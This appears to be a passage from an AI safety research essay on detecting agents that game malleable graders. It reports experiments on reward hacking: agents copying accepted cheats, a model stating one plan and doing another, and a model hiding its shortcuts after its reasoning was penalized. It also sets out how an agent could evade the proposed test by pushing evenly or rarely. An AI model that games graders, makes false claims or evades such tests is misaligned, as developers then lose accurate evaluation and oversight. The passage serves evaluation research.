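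Agents that said they suspected a test cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest, although fear of being caught should have made them cheat less. This comparison is biased because an agent has to find the bait before it can say that it looks like bait, and finding it also gives the agent a chance to cheat. A fair comparison would include only runs in which the agent found the bait.

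Someone could easily misread an agent's intent from its stated plan. Claude Opus 5, asked to design a protein for its manager's assessment, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission because that would misrepresent its own abilities. Its next command opened the submission. A monitor that relied on the stated plan would have cleared this run.

The other result comes from rewording another researcher's chess task. The original instructions said the test measured whether the agent could beat the best chess programs. Phan and colleagues changed this to playing chess against other players. The agents could reach a chess program from their computer, and the evaluation counted consulting it as cheating, although Phan and colleagues note that the original task left it unclear whether such help was allowed. With the new wording, GPT-6 Astra's use of the program fell from 90% of 20 runs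 to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. The change gave the agents no information about how the grader worked, yet its effect was larger than many that a timing test would be designed to detect. If the instructions for a malleable and a firm grader also differ in how achievable the task sounds, that alone could explain any difference in cheating.

### Agents that saw a cheat succeed

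The experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) come closest to testing believed malleability. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code that singled out the test's inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass by breaking the ban on singling out inputs, for example with a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

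When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the record included a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it included only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so training cannot explain the difference.

Several comparisons changed one part of what the agents saw:

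| What gpt-5.6-luna agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no statement about acceptance | 6% |
| Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat submitted to an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

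The effect of the statement about acceptance is the best evidence that agents respond to believing an evaluation is malleable. The statement described how the evaluation worked, gave no example to copy and didn't come from a teammate. Cheating rose from 4 of 68 agents without it to 30 of 68 with it. (The first group worked in teams and the second alone, but agents working alone without the statement cheated about as rarely as those in teams.) Agents were also much more likely to copy identical code when the record marked it as accepted, which supports the same conclusion. Evidence that honest work would fail also increased cheating. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

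The weak effect of rejection is the main evidence against this interpretation. If agents cheated only because they expected the cheat to pass, a reversal with a penalty should have stopped nearly all of them, but two thirds still cheated. One third cheated even though a reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw. In networks of 256 agents, where no code was labeled, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

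However, agents that copied a rejected cheat may still have been trying to get a pass. Honest code failed the faulty test too, so an agent that expected rejection either way had little to lose by cheating. Agents could also run the visible tests and see the cheat pass, even if the record listed it as rejected. The note about a penalty is harder to reconcile with this account, because the penalty applied to cheating but not to honest failure.

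Vaid considers two other explanations. One is that the record showed agents how to cheat. Showing a working cheat without any source to agents working alone raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, so knowing a method has some effect by itself. Vaid finds the other explanation better supported: agents took acceptance as permission. They often cited the acceptance when explaining why they had copied a cheat. In a small open model, internal activity associated with permission was also somewhat stronger when the record labeled the cheat as accepted, though the margins of error overlapped.

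One of Vaid's comparisons helps separate permission from malleability. The record included a note that the visible test was faulty. The cheat would still pass, so the evaluation was as malleable as before, but an agent could no longer assume that the test represented what the user wanted. Cheating by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 86% to 44%. This suggests that much of its cheating depended on seeing the test as legitimate, although the note may also have made the agent expect a closer check. Cheating by gpt-5.6-luna fell much less, from 95% to 81%.

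Cheating also carried over to new problems, mainly within a single conversation. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If the first agents had mainly learned that the evaluator was lenient, they could have written this in their notes. The small difference between 39% and 32% therefore suggests that something else in the conversation kept the cheating going, although the agents may have left the lesson out of their notes.

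Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. But in CheatBench, the same model tried to open a planted proof in 62% of the mathematical research tasks, even though it had the lowest overall score.

Vaid's experiments share several features with the proposed timing test. They were preregistered, they changed one feature of the situation at a time, and the language models that confirmed suspected cheats were not told which condition each agent had been in. The experiments did not include a condition that changed malleability without changing permission, or runs in which acceptance had no consequences. An experimenter could forbid cheating in every run and tell some agents that the visible tests decide the result and others that a set of correct, hidden tests does. Cheating would then help only if the visible tests counted.

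## How an agent could escape the test, and what that costs it

An agent that expects a timing test can try to behave the same way whether the signal is malleable or firm. For a market manipulator, this disguise can cost very little. The manipulator in the earlier illustration held a side bet that paid 10 for each unit of price movement, and price impact was 1 in the morning and 4 in the evening. If it has to buy the same amount x at both times, its profit is 50x − 3.5x², which is largest when x is about 7.1. It could also buy in the same ratio as the honest trader, who bought 5 units in the morning and 2 in the evening.

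| Plan | Morning order | Evening order | Total price movement | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 5 | 8 | 37 | 185 |
| Equal orders | 7.1 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 178.6 |
| Five-to-two pattern | 9.3 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 120.7 |

Placing equal orders costs the manipulator only 3.5% of its profit, because the last units of its best orders added almost nothing. Total price movement also falls by only 3.5%, so the market benefits little. Copying the honest trader's pattern costs the manipulator 35% of its profit. If it also has to match the honest trader's total of 7 units, its profit drops to 95, about half the original.

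Placing equal orders whether or not the price is malleable doesn't clear a trader if an honest one would have bought less when it was. The investigator should compare the suspect's orders with those an honest trader would have placed, but an honest trader doesn't always buy less then. In Kyle's market, for example, an honest trader would place equal orders if price impact rose because insiders' secrets had become more valuable.

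The benchmark for the coding agent doesn't decline either, since an honest agent might make 2 false claims per 100 repairs with or without an independent test log. An agent that made 38 either way would also pass the timing test, but the logs would show that it was unreliable. An agent that makes 10 either way is harder to detect because it looks merely careless. Compared with the agent that made 2 with the log and 38 without it, this agent makes 28 fewer false claims that could have raised its marks and 8 more that the log contradicts.

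An agent gives up more by disguising itself when pushing a malleable signal takes no less effort than pushing a firm one, as with a false sentence in a report. If a manipulator's only cost were x²/2 for an order of size x, its best orders would be 10 on the firm signal and 40 on the malleable one, for a profit of 850. Equal orders of 25 would earn 625, or 26% less. If the firm signal could not move at all, equal orders would halve the best profit. A developer can therefore make an agent give up more to evade the test by including a condition in which the push achieves nothing.

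### Pushing less often

An agent can also push so rarely that the pattern is hard to detect. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling a 2% rate of false claims from a 38% rate takes about 15 runs per condition, but telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. An agent that cut its false claims from 38 to 4 per 100 runs would escape most tests, but it would also give up 34 of its 36 extra false claims, which is most of what the developer wanted. The exception is an agent that saves its pushes for the few runs that matter most, such as an evaluation that decides whether a company releases a model.

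A manipulator may hold back even if nobody is trying to detect it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* models a market in which an early sale pushes the asset's price below the level at which the manipulator's contract pays, and a late purchase can bring it back. But the manipulator's purchases reflect no news about the asset, so the more often market makers expect such purchases, the less they raise the price after any late purchase.

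Let p be the share of measurement windows for which the manipulator buys the contract, and π the chance that an ordinary order comes from an informed trader. The asset is worth either σ or −σ, and the contract pays if the price ends above zero, apart from a little noise in the settlement. The early sale takes the price to −σπ. If the manipulator always pushes after such a sale, the price after a late purchase is

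−σπp / [p + (1 − p)(1 − π²)/2].

When p is zero, the purchase returns the price to exactly zero, and the contract has a 50% chance of paying. As p rises, the purchase has less effect. The table shows what the model's formulas give for a contract that pays 1, using the values in the paper's example (σ = 1, π = 0.3 and noise of up to 0.1 either way).

| Share of windows entered | Chance that the contract pays after a push | Cost of the push | Profit per push | Profit per 1,000 windows |
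|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 32% | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 8.3% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The manipulator does best by entering about 4% of the windows and pushing only in the half where the early trade has gone against it. An investigator who expected a push in every malleable window would find none in about 98 out of 100.

This restraint requires market makers to know how often the manipulator enters. The model assumes they do because they could learn the rate from Polymarket, which opens a new Bitcoin contract every five minutes and records all trades publicly. A manipulator who took prices as given would raise that rate until a push earned nothing, which in this example happens at about 8%.

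The discount also hurts honest buyers, because market makers can't tell an ordinary late purchase from an attempt to push the price, so they respond less to both. In the paper's example, an ordinary buyer's contract costs the same as it would in a market without a manipulator, but it pays out 47% of the time instead of 50%.

### Could a grader discount in the same way?

A market maker who mistakes an attempt to move the price for real information loses money, and sees enough orders to learn from the mistake. A grader typically reads one report at a time and faces no penalty for accepting a false claim. To discount claims the way a market maker discounts orders, the grader would need an estimate of how often similar claims are false when nobody can check them. The developer would have to obtain that rate from audits, update it as the agent changes, and give it to the grader.

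Suppose a repair deserves a 6 without evidence of testing and an 8 with it, and the pass mark is 7. If a share t of the agent's claims about testing are true, a grader that discounts correctly gives every report with such a claim 6 + 2t. When 60% of the claims are true, the mark is 7.2, so false reports still pass. When 40% are true, the mark is 6.8, so honest reports fail too. With a pass mark, discounting may therefore change no results until it fails every report that claims testing. An honest agent's best response would be to supply evidence that the grader can check.

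Discounting might not make a dishonest agent hold back either. The manipulator in the model is one trader, who is worse off whenever the market becomes more suspicious. But if a developer runs thousands of copies of an agent, each false claim raises one run's mark, while the loss of trust is spread over all later runs. A copy that cares only about its own mark has no reason to protect the others' credibility, so false claims should continue until they no longer raise marks.

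### When the test becomes a training target

A developer with a working timing test may be tempted to train the agent to pass it, for example by penalizing the difference between its rates of false claims with and without a log. The agent that made 2 false claims with a log and 38 without could avoid the penalty by making 2 in both conditions, which is what the developer wants. But it could also avoid the penalty by making 20 in both, or 38 in both, and ordinary rewards for high marks would favor the versions that keep some useful false claims.

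Google has seen something similar happen to a different warning sign. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

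Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with reward hacking appeared, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

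This is only an analogy for the timing test. The penalty applied to the model's words, and Google did not vary how malleable the evaluation was or report when the model took its shortcuts. A model can also stop mentioning a shortcut and keep the reward from it, whereas hiding a pattern in its actions usually means giving up some pushes that would have raised its reward or adding useless ones. Training may therefore weaken timing as evidence less than it weakens written reasoning, especially if the evaluation really is firm in one condition, but there appears to be no experiment on this.

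In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues from OpenAI's work on written reasoning that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior, because the model will learn to defeat it. This rule is hard to follow strictly, because a developer who discards every model that fails the timing test is also selecting for models that pass.

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models. Seventy are honest, 25 manipulate their graders in a pattern that the test detects, and 5 manipulate them evenly. Discarding the 25 cuts the share of manipulative models from 30% to about 7%. Repeating the test would catch none of the remaining manipulators, since they can all pass it. If the developer then trains new models from the survivors and selects again, the test will become less informative each time. The developer can slow this down by using the test rarely and keeping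 some versions of it for a final check.

### Making the signal firmer

A developer can also make the signal harder to move, so that there is less to gain from manipulating it. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, examine this choice for financial benchmarks. In their model, an administrator estimates an asset's value from the prices of several trades and decides how much weight f(s) to give a trade of size s. A trader whose other contracts gain R for each unit by which the benchmark rises can trade at a distorted price, at a cost of γs for each unit of distortion. The distortion is unprofitable at every size if

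R f(s) ≤ γs.

The administrator can satisfy this condition by lowering f, which makes the benchmark firmer, or by raising γ, for example by making detection and punishment more likely. If better detection doubles γ, the administrator can give the same trade twice the weight without making manipulation profitable.

Small trades should get almost no weight because they are cheap to distort. Duffie and Dworczak also find that the best weight levels off for large trades, since the traders with the most to gain would otherwise choose those. This suggests that a grader should give little weight to evidence that is easy to fake, such as a confident sentence, and should not let any one piece of evidence dominate the mark.

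The paper's most useful result for a developer is that preventing all manipulation may be a mistake. In one example, ten traders have exposures of up to 5 in either direction, and γ is 1. To deter all of them, the administrator must weight trades strictly in proportion to size, which gives the benchmark an average squared error of 1/6, or about 0.167. If the weights rise faster at first and then level off, each trader manipulates with a probability of one in five, but the error falls to about 0.16 because the benefit of using honest trades better outweighs the damage from dishonest ones. If nobody manipulated, equal weights would give an error of 0.10. Similarly, a grader that ignores the agent's report is immune to boasting but also misses honest warnings about what the repair does not cover.

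Averaging several graders' marks is the simplest way to make a mark less malleable. If a false claim raises one grader's mark from 6 to 8 and leaves four others at 6, the average rises only to 6.4. Taking the median instead keeps the mark at 6, but if the claim fools three graders, the median rises to 8 and the average only to 7.2. Duffie and Dworczak note that a median can reduce the incentive to manipulate, but that its effect on accuracy is unknown when traders choose their trades strategically. A panel of five costs about five times as much as one grader. If all five share the same weakness, the average still rises by two points.

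Measuring over a longer period also dilutes a push. Polymarket's 60-second average, for example, cut the effect of a ten-second push to a sixth. More honest trading before settlement helps by moving the price away from the threshold. In the example from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, the chance that a push could decide the outcome falls from 50% after one round of honest trading to about 15% after ten and about 1% after fifty.

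An AI agent can get around longer measurement more easily than a trader can, because repeating a false claim takes it little effort. If a pass depends on the average mark for 50 repairs, a false claim that adds two points to one repair's mark raises the average by only 0.04 points. But an agent that makes such a claim in every report still raises the average by two points. Longer measurement therefore protects better against occasional false claims than against habitual ones. It also delays feedback, and in training, a single score for 50 repairs gives little information about which were good.

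Another option is to choose at random when to score the work and which grader scores it. Let q be the chance that a strict grader checks a claim, G the value of an undeserved pass and F the penalty for getting caught. A false claim is worthwhile if

(1 − q)G > qF.

If the developer checks 10% of reports, the penalty must be at least nine times the value of a pass to deter an agent that weighs the two. The penalty must also leave the agent worse off than if it had failed honestly. If untested work would fail anyway and a caught liar only fails, the agent risks nothing by lying. But large penalties punish honest mistakes severely, and under random assignment two equally good repairs may get different marks.

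Randomization weakens the timing test if the agent never knows which grader it will face, because it then has no reason to vary its behavior from run to run. The developer can fix this by announcing different odds of a strict grader and comparing the agent's false claims under each. If a false claim gains two points unless a strict grader checks it, an agent that expects a check 10% of the time can gain 1.8 points on average, while one that expects a check 90% of the time can gain only 0.2.

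Hidden checks don't change what the agent believes about its graders. A developer who secretly verifies a sample of reports learns how often the agent makes false claims when it thinks nobody will notice, and can correct the grades before training on them, much as Moya and colleagues did by checking a quarter of accepted answers. The checks cost money and are useful only while they stay hidden. If training penalizes the false claims they uncover, the agent may learn which kinds of work the developer tends to check. If the developer has told the agent that no checks exist, it may also stop believing what it is told about its graders, and the timing test depends on that belief.

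The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability causally affect whether it games a task. That is encouraging for a developer who wants firmer grading to deter gaming, but it also means that the model's behavior in a test may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere if it can tell the two apart. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario a model has been given. It regards this reasoning as harmless in itself but necessary for getting around safeguards, and warns that models may stop writing it down as training continues.

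Firmer grading can hide differences between agents, whichever of these methods is used. If every grader is firm, an agent that would make 38 false claims without a log may behave the same as one that would make 2, and the developer can't tell them apart. This matters if the agent will later work where firm grading is impossible, such as on long research projects that nobody has time to check.

The developer could keep a small share of runs malleable for testing and leave their scores out of training. By the earlier formula, distinguishing a 10% rate of pushes from a 22% rate takes about 140 runs per condition, so setting aside 5% of 3,000 runs, or 150, would be enough. But the rarer weak graders become, the easier it is for an agent to recognize one as a test. The developer would have to make some of the test graders resemble the weak graders the agent will meet in real work.
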